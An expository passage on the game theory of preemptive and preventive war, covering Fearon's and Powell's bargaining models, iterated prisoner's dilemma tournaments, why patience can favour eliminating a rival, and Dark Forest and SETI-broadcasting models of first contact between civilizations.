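Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995) found only three preemptive wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack in 1967.

Even the First World War is a poor match for the bargaining model. Fearon observes that European leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. They began to worry about losing the chance to strike first only late in the crisis, and even then they saw political disadvantages in starting the war. Fearon concludes that the advantage of attacking first probably narrowed the range of possible deals and so made other causes of war more dangerous.

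Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted preemptive and preventive wars together, using databases covering 79 interstate wars from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. He included a war if a state that accepted the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. Between 19 and 33 per cent of the wars qualified, depending on the coding rules, and his best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars.

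Lindley could not separate the two kinds because the databases do not record how close the threat was. If Reiter's count is roughly right, though, most of these wars must have been preventive. The coding also assumes the motive, but a state that generally accepts the status quo may still attack for some other reason.

The simplest explanation for so few preemptive wars, given in Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, is that the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the losses from war. Governments also work to reduce that advantage, for instance by dispersing aircraft or hiding missiles, so the worst situations may be rare because governments anticipated them. The counts also leave out attacks that never grew into wars, such as Israel's raid on Osirak, which killed far too few people to appear in Lindley's data.

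The record is good evidence that fear of a first strike does not often cause wars between states by itself. It is much weaker evidence on whether fear contributes to wars that have other causes, and it is also weak evidence about agents unlike states. A state can usually survive the first strike, and conquering one takes a lot of resources. If a single strike could reliably destroy a rival using few resources, the first-strike advantage would be close to 1 and the costs of war close to 0, and no war in these databases resembles that.

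### When a rival is growing stronger

Fearon considers preventive motives more common and more important than preemptive ones. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But an expected loss of strength doesn't explain war any better than greed does, because a rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak and should be willing to buy off its declining neighbour.

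Suppose North and South share a harvest worth one unit per period, with a discount factor of 0.9, so all the harvests from now on are worth 10. War destroys a fifth of that value, the winner takes the remaining 8, and the loser gets nothing. North would win a war today with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth 5.6 to North.

South will be stronger next period and wants to avoid a war until then. The most it can hand over now is the whole harvest, worth 1. Once it is strong, it will offer North only as much as North could then get by fighting. If North's chance of winning falls to 0.3 by then, the later offer will be 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is worth 2.16 today. Adding the harvest brings the total to 3.16, which is too little to stop North from attacking. If North's chance falls only to 0.65, the later offer will be 5.2, or 4.68 today. The total is then 5.68, which is enough to keep North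 from attacking.

Nobody in this example is mistaken. South would gladly promise to stay generous, and North would accept if it could believe the promise, but South will gain by demanding more once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked later. In his example of the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had no reason to fear an Iraqi invasion, but an Iraq that controlled much of the region's oil could have used that oil as leverage.

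North's dilemma depends partly on who will set the terms after South has grown. In the calculation above, which follows Fearon's model, South sets them and keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Powell instead works out the most a rising side could credibly offer. South will never settle for less than it could get by fighting, but it might settle for exactly that and leave the rest to North.

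| North's chance of winning next period | Value to North of fighting now | Best offer if South dictates later | Best offer if South takes only what it could win by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 5.6 | 5.68 | 7.48 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.16 | 4.96 |

If North's chance will stay above about 0.64, North can accept peace even on South's terms. If its chance will fall below about 0.39, no credible offer is good enough and war is certain. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the two sides will bargain later.

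Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with the bargaining surplus, which is the value that both sides together would save by not fighting. Here the surplus is 10 − 5.6 − 2.4 = 2, because fighting now is worth 5.6 to North and 2.4 to South. Let B be the total value of the harvests, and let M be what a side can secure by fighting. War is certain if

δ × M(South, next period) − M(South, now) > B − M(North, now) − M(South, now).

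If North's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, South's prospects from war rise from 2.4 to 5.6. Discounting the 5.6 gives 5.04, which is 2.64 more than South could secure now. That difference exceeds the surplus of 2, so there is a war. If North's chance will fall only to 0.65, the difference is 0.12, well below the surplus. If the players are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of the future, a shift in the chance of winning greater than d/(1 − d) makes war certain. When d is a fifth, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

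Colin Krainin argued in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that gradual shifts can also lead to war. Suppose that North's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.5 next period and to 0.3 the period after. On the generous terms in the last column of the table, neither step alone is large enough to cause a war. But North can look two periods ahead. If it doesn't fight, it will receive at best two whole harvests, worth 1.9, and then whatever South can credibly leave it, worth 3.56 today. The total of 5.46 is less than the 5.6 it can get by fighting, so North attacks at once.

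### From growth rates to the odds of winning

These models take the change in the odds of winning as given. Powell mentions unequal economic growth as one source of this change, and it is the obvious one for expanding agents. To connect growth to the odds, suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources. A side with 70 units then beats a side with 30 with probability 0.7. This is a simplification, because an advantage for defenders would weaken the link between resources and victory.

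Under this assumption, growth changes the odds only when the two sides grow at different rates. If North and South both double in size, the odds stay the same and North has no new reason to attack. The table shows how much South would have to grow in one period, while North does not grow, before North would prefer to attack. It uses the payoffs above and assumes that South will dictate terms later.

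| North's share of resources now | Growth by South that leads North to attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 73% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 78% |

A very small rival is not an urgent threat, because even fast growth barely changes the odds. A side that is already weak also has less reason to attack, since it would probably lose. The pressure to attack is greatest when the rival is smaller but no longer negligible. If South begins with 5 units against North's 95 and grows by 50 per cent per period, North leaves it alone for two periods and attacks in the third, when South has about 11 units. A neighbour that has tolerated a small rival's growth for some time may therefore still attack it soon.

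The percentages depend on the payoffs and on the length of a period. Growth of 32 per cent would be far more unusual over one year than over a decade, and the meaning of a discount factor of 0.9 also depends on the period's length. Anyone applying the model to a real rivalry has to decide how long a deal can last before the stronger side reopens it.

The losses from war also matter. Fearon's original model treats them as a fixed amount, which becomes trivial next to the value of the future when players are very patient, so almost any lasting shift in power makes war look attractive. Powell's model removes this effect by letting war destroy a share of the future's value. An agent that expects to fight once and then enjoy the results for millions of years would need to know whether the damage will be temporary or permanent.

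### Concessions that change the balance

A rising side that expects to be attacked has a reason to give up some of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the European custom of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory might allow its rivals to gain some too. This works only if a state can hand over some of its strength. Before 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise not to use its growing power against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Austria-Hungary could not have relied on that promise, because once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to give way to Russian demands.

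Fearon does not think this reasoning alone caused the First World War. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't.

Land raises a further problem because it is valuable in itself and also makes whoever holds it stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands themselves were worth far too little to justify a war, but Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked.

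Repeated concessions of this kind do not always lead the weaker side to fight. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the stronger side takes land piece by piece. If each small transfer changes the odds only slightly, the weaker side never finds it worthwhile to resist. War occurs only if one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. In Powell's version, war destroys a share of future benefits. If that share is a fifth, the odds must jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

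Powell adds a reason to attack that requires no shift in power. Peace may require each side to keep enough weapons to deter the other, and those weapons cost something every year. Suppose that in peace North receives half of every harvest, worth 5 in total, while a war that it would win with probability 0.5 is worth 4. If guarding the border costs North more than a tenth of a unit per period, peace is worth less than 4 and North would rather fight and be rid of the expense. President Eisenhower considered a similar possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

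The people who decide on war may also have interests of their own. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war than if it accepts a settlement. Its domestic rivals would gain by promising it a generous share of the benefits of peace, but it cannot trust them to keep the promise once they take power. The country may then go to war even though a settlement would have been better for the country as a whole.

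### Growing civilizations that cannot bargain

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated civilizations in space that can't talk to each other or divide anything between them. They call the resulting attacks pre-emptive, but the ones that interested them most are preventive, because a strong civilization destroys a weaker one that may overtake it.

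Each simulation contains two civilizations at random points on a square. A civilization's technology level runs from 0 to 1 and follows an S-shaped curve over time. Civilizations differ in how fast they grow and in the age at which growth takes off. A civilization can observe and attack only what lies within its reach. Its reach increases with its technology level and covers the whole square once that level is above about 0.96.

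At each step, the program picks one civilization at random to act. It can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack succeeds if the target is within reach and weaker than the attacker. The target then returns to age zero and can grow again. Hiding makes a civilization look less advanced than it is, though each further attempt adds less. Civilizations observe each other's technology with some error even when neither hides.

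A civilization loses 1 if it is destroyed. Kuusela and Roy varied the reward for attacking between −0.2 and 0.1. A negative reward mostly represents moral reluctance. They call civilizations with a reward of 0 "selfish" and those with a reward of −0.1 "weakly universalist", which means giving some weight to others' welfare. The winner takes no territory or resources.

The simulation also varies how deeply civilizations reason about one another. A level 0 civilization acts at random. A level 1 civilization assumes the other is at level 0. A level 2 civilization assumes the other is at level 1, and so forms beliefs about what the other believes. Civilizations at levels 1 and 2 simulate many possible futures and choose the action with the best average result under their assumptions about the other, rather than looking for an equilibrium.

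In runs of a hundred steps, attacks were rare when the reward for attacking was negative, about a quarter of all actions when it was 0, and about half when it was positive. The share reached half because the stronger civilization attacked on nearly every turn while the weaker one could not reach it. Kuusela and Roy found that frequent attacks kept the weaker civilization so undeveloped that the stronger one, which looks only a limited distance ahead, did not recognize it as a future threat. Many of these attacks therefore happened because attacking carried no penalty, not to prevent a future threat.

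Kuusela and Roy studied preventive attacks directly by setting up cases in which the weaker civilization might soon overtake the stronger one. They varied how likely each side thought this was, and what it believed the other side expected. They then calculated the best first action for each civilization.

| What the stronger civilization assumes about the weaker one | Attacking is free | Attacking costs 0.1 |
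|---|---|---|
| It acts at random | Always attacks | Attacks more often when more certain that the weaker one will overtake it |
| It reasons at level 1 and has the same motives | Always attacks | Never attacks |
| It reasons at level 1 and has an even chance of being selfish | Not tested | Attacks in up to about 23 per cent of cases |

A reluctant civilization at level 1 sometimes strikes first because a neighbour that acts at random may attack for no reason once it is strong. At level 2, the civilization recognizes that a reluctant neighbour would gain nothing by attacking after overtaking it, because the older civilization would then be too weak to threaten anyone, so it can let itself be overtaken. If the neighbour may be selfish, being overtaken is dangerous again, and some of the first strikes return.

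The paper's title is misleading about this result. When motives were known, deeper reasoning made reluctant civilizations more peaceful. Doubt about motives undid part of that improvement. Kuusela and Roy did not test the same doubt at level 1, so their results can't show that deeper reasoning makes doubt more dangerous.

The evidence for the effect of doubt is also thin. The margin of error on the 23 per cent figure is almost 25 percentage points, so that figure alone does not rule out zero. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because the stronger civilization never attacked when it thought the other would probably not overtake it, but attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of cases when it was most confident of being overtaken.

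Doubt about the neighbour's motives had a clearer effect on the weaker civilization. A reluctant weaker civilization hardly ever hid when it knew its neighbour was reluctant too, but hid in roughly 30 to 50 per cent of cases when the neighbour might be selfish. Hiding can help only by changing the neighbour's beliefs, so a level 1 civilization, which thinks its neighbour acts at random, has no reason to hide.

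Kuusela and Roy suggest that their findings may help explain why ceasefires are fragile, and recommend international coordination through bodies such as the United Nations. Both ideas extrapolate far from a simulation of two civilizations that cannot communicate. The model also assumes that observations and attacks arrive instantly, that every successful attack destroys its target, and that each civilization knows where the other is.

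The peaceful result at level 2 also depends on the assumption that a civilization gains nothing but safety from attacking a weaker neighbour. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the stronger side can demand a larger share of whatever the two dispute. A civilization that wanted its neighbour's territory would still have a reason to attack after becoming the stronger of the two. The older civilization would then have good reason to strike early, even if it knew its neighbour's motives exactly.

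## Repeated meetings, and strikes that end the game

Neighbours usually meet more than once, so a settlement that attacks this year may suffer retaliation next year. Suppose North and South play the prisoner's dilemma every season, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, without knowing which season will be the last. Game theorists call this the iterated prisoner's dilemma. For now, a strike is only a raid on the other side's crops, so the victim survives and can raid in return.

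South holds until North raids, then raids every season after that. North gets 3 a season if it never raids, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. If it raids now, it gets 5 this season and 1 in every later one, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good for North when δ is 1/2 or more. Peace is worth 30 and the raid 14 when δ is 0.9, but about 4.3 and 5.4 when δ is 0.3. In general, permanent retaliation deters a raid when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from raiding a side that holds (here 5), R the payoff when both hold (3), and P the payoff when both raid (1).

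Peace requires more patience when retaliation is milder. If South raids back only once for each of North's raids, North can take 5 this season, get 0 the next and then return to peace. Two seasons of peace are worth 3 + 3δ, which is at least 5 only when δ is 2/3 or more.

Both thresholds depend on there being no known last season. If North and South knew which season was the last, neither could threaten to retaliate afterward, so both would raid in that season. Nothing they did in the season before could change that, so they would raid in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

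Patient players can sustain other arrangements besides permanent retaliation. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce are the result of some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself, which here is 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved this for players who discount the future, in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

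Lasting peace can be an equilibrium, but so can an arrangement in which North raids every third season and South tolerates it. North's average payoff is then about 3.7 and South's is 2, which is still better for South than permanent war. Mutual raiding is also always an equilibrium. Rasmusen (1992) states the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The theorem proves that patient players can keep the peace, but not that they are likely to.

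### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament to find out how to play the game well. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reports that 14 scientists submitted programs and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the one with the most total points won.

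Tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 programs, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs and match lengths that the entrants did not know, and tit for tat won again. He credited its success to four qualities: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily understand it.

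Later work confirmed tit for tat's victory but limited what can be concluded from it. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent. The conditions favoured cooperation. Programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves, and Axelrod had drawn the match lengths as if each round had only a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.997. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer programs, Borufsen's did best of the originals but came only 16th. Researchers had trained most of the programs ranked above it by computer.

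Tit for tat's results also depended on the tournament format. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five, with a final between the group winners. Of the 756,756 possible divisions, tit for tat won 11 per cent and one of its rivals won 30 per cent. When they counted pairings won instead of points, tit for tat came last, because it can never outscore the player it is facing. This does no harm if a settlement cares only about its own harvest, but it is a weakness if a slightly richer neighbour can use its lead to conquer.

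Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. Defectors took the top places once the chance of a match ending after each round reached about one in ten. That corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, well above the 1/2 at which permanent retaliation deters a raid. The 1/2 threshold assumes an opponent that retaliates, but a mixed field also contains players that a defector can exploit.

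The size of the payoffs also changes how people play. In older experiments that Rapoport and colleagues cite, cooperation ranged from 27 to 77 per cent across seven prisoner's dilemmas. It was lowest when a lone defector gained 50 and its victim lost 50, while each player gained 1 from mutual cooperation and lost 1 from mutual defection. With those payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation only if δ is at least 0.96. More tempting attacks therefore weaken the case for peace even when both players are sure to survive.

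### When a strike removes the other player

South can retaliate only if it survives. Suppose North still gets 3 a season from peace, but can now launch an all-out surprise attack that reduces its payoff by 4 once. With probability 0.7 the attack destroys South, and North gets 5 that season and every season after. Otherwise the attack fails and starts a war in which North gets 1 a season.

After the attack, North averages 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1, or 3.8 a season, which is 0.8 more than it gets under peace. These gains are worth 0.8/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds the loss of 4 when δ is above 0.8. The table compares the attack with peace and with an ordinary raid followed by permanent retaliation. It assumes that a raid puts South on guard, so North can't raid first and launch its surprise attack later.

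| Discount factor | Peace | Raid | All-out strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 34.0 |

North raids if it is impatient, keeps the peace if it is moderately patient, and tries to destroy its neighbour if it is very patient. Greater patience makes a raid less attractive, because the gain comes at once and the losses come later, but it makes an all-out strike more attractive, because North takes the losses at once and expects to gain over all the seasons that follow.

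Growth also makes a strike more attractive. If every seasonal payoff rises by 5 per cent a year, a discount factor of 0.77 has the same effect as one of about 0.81, which is high enough for North to strike. South can make the same calculation, which adds the fear of attack described earlier.

The folk theorem assumes that the same players face the same game in every period. A strike that destroys South ends that game, so this example does not contradict the theorem, but it is a counterexample to the common inference that agents who care about the distant future will be peaceful.

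### Why a longer future can favour war

In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) used this idea to explain wars in which neither side is mistaken. If an advantage over the opponent today carries into the future, the rewards of winning compound and can outweigh the waste of fighting. A side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

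The effect can also occur when the future is finite. Suppose the valley's harvest is worth 100 each season and each side spends 30 a season on arms. In peace, they split the harvest and each keeps 20 after paying for arms. A war destroys 30 of the first season's harvest, and each side has an even chance of winning. The winner takes everything from then on and needs no more arms, while the loser gets nothing. Each side's expected payoff from fighting is therefore 5 in the first season (0.5 × 70 − 30) and 50 in each later season (0.5 × 100).

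War lowers each side's payoff by 15 in the first season and raises it by 30 in every season after that. With only one season, both sides should settle. With two, war is better when δ is above 1/2. The threshold falls to about 0.37 with three seasons and to 1/3 with an unlimited number. War can therefore still be the better choice when both sides know which season is the last, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a known last season destroys the basis for peace.

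These numbers come from McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. In their model, which has no last season, war destroys an amount D once, while in an armed peace the two sides together spend E on arms every season. War is better when δ exceeds D/(D + E). Powell made a similar point about the expense of deterrence. Unlike in Fearon's account of preventive war, neither side has to be gaining on the other, and the two sides in the example are identical.

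The model depends on the sides being unable to enforce a lasting agreement to disarm, and on war changing their future positions in a way that a settlement does not. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, extended the result to contests in which one side drops out only after losing several small conflicts, rather than a single battle.

If the two sides also choose how much to spend on arms, patience has an even stronger effect, because the prize they arm over is worth more. When war destroys half of one season's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the spending. Smith and colleagues (2014) object in *The Costs of Conflict* that better-armed sides also do more damage when they fight, which makes cooperation more likely. In the formula, doubling E from 60 to 120 lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/5, but if D doubles as well, the threshold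 stays at 1/3.

### An experiment with splitting and flipping

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer paired them and told each pair the chance that their match would continue after each round. Each person then chose "split" or "flip". If both chose split, they received 20 points each in every round. If either chose flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing in later ones.

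| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Share of choices that were "flip" | Share of pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

People chose conflict more than twice as often when the match could continue. McBride and Skaperdas took their three probabilities of continuing from an earlier experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when the game was more likely to continue. Patience alone cannot explain the opposite results, so the difference must come from the games.

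The effect came almost entirely from having any future at all. The difference between 63 and 66 per cent is too small to distinguish from chance, and only one of the three sessions showed a clear rise. Thirty-nine of the 72 individuals flipped more often at both higher probabilities than at zero, as the model predicts, but five never flipped and three always did. Some may have disliked risk, and others may have misunderstood the game.

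The design also makes conflict easier to choose than it would be in real life. Each person made one choice per match, and a settlement in the first round applied to every later round, so nobody could build trust or retaliate. In the longer matches, flipping raised both players' expected points, so only an aversion to risk or inequality would have kept them from flipping. The loser's 30 points were worth less than a dollar. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the value of removing a rival, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so when they could lose their lives.

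McBride and Skaperdas add that patience also gives both sides more reason to build courts and other institutions that could enforce disarmament. A longer future may therefore make war more likely unless the two sides can build such institutions, in which case it may make peace more likely.

### Errors and misread signals

Agents in the calculations above always do what they intend and see exactly what the other side did. Tit for tat performs badly without those assumptions. If North raids once by mistake, South raids the next season, North raids the season after, and they keep taking turns, so each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Another mistake may restore peace or start mutual raiding. Over a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table and average only 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

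When Knight and colleagues gave each move in the second tournament a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program, which can escape from alternating raids, came 10th, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports tournaments with 5 per cent errors, in which the best program was one designed to allow for errors.

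A simple remedy is to ignore some defections. If both settlements ignore a third of the raids against them, an accidental raid leads on average to only two more before peace returns. But if a settlement ignored more than half of all raids, a neighbor that always raided it would get more than the 3 a season it gets from peace.

A side may also have to infer what happened from indirect evidence, such as a poor harvest that theft or bad weather could have caused. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that patient players can still sustain the full range of outcomes if everyone sees the same evidence and cheating by one player leaves a different statistical pattern from cheating by another. It matters that the evidence is shared. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, conclude that public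 misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict.

All these remedies work only if both sides survive the mistake. Suppose each season carries a 1 per cent chance that one settlement launches an all-out strike by accident, and that such a strike destroys its target with probability 0.7. Even if both sides forgive every strike that fails, the chance that one destroys the other within a hundred seasons is about even.

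As in Schelling's argument, the possibility of a mistake also gives North a stronger reason to strike on purpose. At a discount factor of 0.75, peace with a neighbour that never strikes is worth 12 to North, and an all-out strike is worth 11.2. If South has a 3 per cent chance of striking by mistake in each season after this one, and destruction counts as 0 for North, peace is worth only about 11.1, so North does better to strike first.

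An uncertain warning is harder to handle for the same reason. If North is unsure whether South has raided its fields, it can give South the benefit of the doubt and lose at most a season's crops. But when an all-out attack might be coming, North may lose every future season by waiting or destroy an innocent neighbour by responding.

### What decides between the two results

Patience can protect peace or threaten it, depending first on whether a strike can eliminate the other side. If it can't, an attack only starts a war with a payoff of 1 a season instead of 3, which gives a patient agent a strong reason not to attack. Most of the strikes by states discussed earlier left the target able to respond, so the iterated prisoner's dilemma fits them better than the elimination game does.

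Suppose a strike eliminates the rival with probability q. Let W be what the winner keeps each season and L what a failed strike leaves. Patience can make the strike worthwhile only if qW + (1 − q)L is greater than the payoff of peace. The table gives the discount factor above which North should strike, with the other payoffs as before.

| Chance of success | Winner keeps 4 a season | Winner keeps 5 | Winner keeps 6 |
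|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | Never | 0.875 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.6 | 0.375 |

W is easy to overestimate. It includes the loser's land and the resources the winner no longer spends guarding against the loser, minus the damage to the land and the resources needed to hold it. If there are other rivals, the winner still needs its guards, and some of those rivals may treat the winner as more dangerous than before. W is therefore larger when two settlements are alone in a valley than when they fight the same war in a crowded region.

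A failed strike can also leave North much worse off than an unprofitable war would. If retaliation makes North lose 2 a season, L is −2 instead of 1. The average after a strike with a 0.7 chance of success then falls to 2.9, so North should never attack.

With W at 5 and L at 1, an agent that barely discounts the future and cares only about its average payoff would strike even with only a 51 per cent chance of success, risking endless war for an average gain of 0.04 a season. An agent that values a second valley less than its first would assign W a lower value and might never take that gamble, however patient it was.

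## First contact between civilizations that cannot communicate

Civilizations around different stars would have few chances to build trust. If they live 50 light-years apart, a question and its answer take a century. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the threat of permanent retaliation keeps the peace only when the discount factor from one round to the next is at least 1/2. A civilization that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year weights a payoff a century away at 0.37, below that threshold. At 0.1 per cent a year the weight is 0.90, so very patient civilizations might still deter each other, provided both would survive an attack.

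### The Dark Forest argument

The best-known argument about such meetings comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*. Its character Luo Ji founds "cosmic sociology", a science of relations between civilizations. He pictures the universe as a dark forest in which every civilization is an armed hunter, and concludes that a civilization should hide and should destroy any other it detects before the other can do the same.

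RADII's *Liu Cixin’s Cosmic Sociology Brings Optimism to Chinese Sci-Fi* sets out the two axioms Luo Ji starts from: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. The novel adds a "chain of suspicion" and a "technological explosion". Each of these four premises has a counterpart in game theory.

| Premise in the novel | Feature of a game |
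|---|---|
| Survival comes first | Destruction is worse than any other loss |
| Civilizations grow, but resources are limited | One side's growth eventually leaves less for the others |
| Chain of suspicion: neither side can be sure what the other intends, or what the other thinks of it | Each player's motives are private, and talk changes nobody's beliefs |
| Technological explosion: a backward civilization can advance very quickly | Power may shift suddenly and by a large amount |

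*The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* compares this reasoning with neorealism, a theory of international relations that also assumes actors seek to survive and can never be sure of each other's intentions. In this comparison, the Dark Forest is an extreme form of the security dilemma.

The two axioms are not enough to justify a strike. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026), a derivation on a personal website, gives four situations that the Dark Forest argument has to rule out, because in each of them civilizations that put survival first could still share a finite universe peacefully. The civilizations might be able to verify each other's intentions, a stronger power might enforce their agreements, defence might be much easier than attack, or they might live close enough together to deal with each other often.

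The survival premise is also stricter than it sounds, because it means that a civilization prefers any future in which it survives to any in which it does not. Ou shows that ordinary payoffs can represent this preference if all other gains and losses have a limit. For example, if nothing else can add or subtract more than 10, counting destruction as a loss of more than 20 is enough. If a civilization's possible gains have no limit, no finite loss from destruction is large enough.

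Ou's formal model does not include limited resources. Scarcity may make a neighbour more likely to become dangerous, but the reason to strike is fear, as in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar.

The technological explosion resembles the shifts in power that Fearon and Powell studied, except that nobody can predict its size. Ou points out that this unpredictability makes every neighbour a threat only if sudden advances can be of any size, because then even the most backward civilization might become deadly before a message could reach it and a reply come back. With an upper limit on advances, a civilization that starts far enough behind cannot catch up in that time.

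### Whether to broadcast

A civilization that has found no others must first decide whether to announce itself. *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence* (de Vladar, 2012, *International Journal of Astrobiology*) compares two options, only listening for signals or also broadcasting. No player can choose to strike, and an attack appears only as a loss that Earth may suffer after broadcasting.

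In one of his numerical examples, broadcasting lowers the payoff by 1, contact in which both sides broadcast raises it by 200, and being exploited lowers it by 1,000. Earth then has these payoffs:

| | The others only listen | The others broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only listens | 0 | 2 |
| Earth broadcasts to friendly civilizations | −1 | 200 |
| Earth broadcasts to hostile civilizations | −1,001 | 200 |

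De Vladar describes the hostile case as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone stays silent. That is correct only if mutual contact is worth less than hearing a signal without sending one. With the payoffs above, Earth should broadcast if it is sure the others are broadcasting, even if they are hostile, so the game is an assurance game. If all civilizations are friendly, broadcasting is worthwhile when more than about 0.5 per cent of them broadcast. If half are hostile, the threshold rises to 72 per cent.

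Since nobody knows either proportion, de Vladar treats every possible value of each as equally likely. He then divides the possibilities into those where broadcasting is better and those where listening is better, and looks for the broadcasting frequency that makes the average payoff equal in the two groups. If c is the cost of broadcasting and e is the loss from being exploited, that frequency is roughly 2(c + 1)/e. This result applies only while the reward from contact is less than about a sixth of e, and if the reward is larger, Earth should stay silent.

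The odd result is that Earth should broadcast to one star in 250 if contact is worth 10, but to none if it is worth 200. De Vladar explains that when contact is very valuable, Earth can profit from fewer broadcasts and has less need to hurry.

A player who wanted the highest average payoff would not follow de Vladar's rule. Under his own assumptions about what is likely, listening has an average payoff of 1, while broadcasting has an average payoff of −245.5 if contact is worth 10. Broadcasting overtakes listening only when contact is worth more than 503, so this player would never broadcast below that value and always broadcast above it. If contact is worth 10, Earth would lose nearly everything it expects to gain from listening by following de Vladar's rule. His payoffs help show what the decision depends on, but there is little support for the frequency he recommends.

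He also converts the payoffs into money, putting the scale of the project at 0.1 to 1 billion euros and the loss from exploitation at about 10 trillion, ten times a common estimate of the cost of the Iraq war. The rule then gives a broadcast rate of between one star in 100,000 and one in 10,000. That means 10 to 100 broadcasts in a survey of a million stars, or about two once he allows for stars without civilizations. He thinks exploitation is unlikely in any case, because two species would rarely need the same resources and crossing interstellar space to seize them would make little sense.

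### When messages cannot be translated

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue in *A Game of Stars* (*Futures*, 2018) that talking would fail to prevent a war after first contact, even if both sides were honest. According to an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from how people use them in a particular context, so someone can learn a completely unknown language only by interacting with its speakers. Radio signals between stars lack a shared context, and each reply takes too long for useful interaction, so the two sides could not come to understand each other by exchanging them. That would rule out the messages that often prevent an arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's game.

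Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis describe contact, without formal mathematics, as a game in which fear pushes both sides to attack, the risk-dominant choice. Kuusela and Roy point out that the argument also assumes advanced civilizations could easily build weapons capable of devastating one another. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival. They add that even the location of another civilization would be dangerous information, because anyone who had it could easily make contact.

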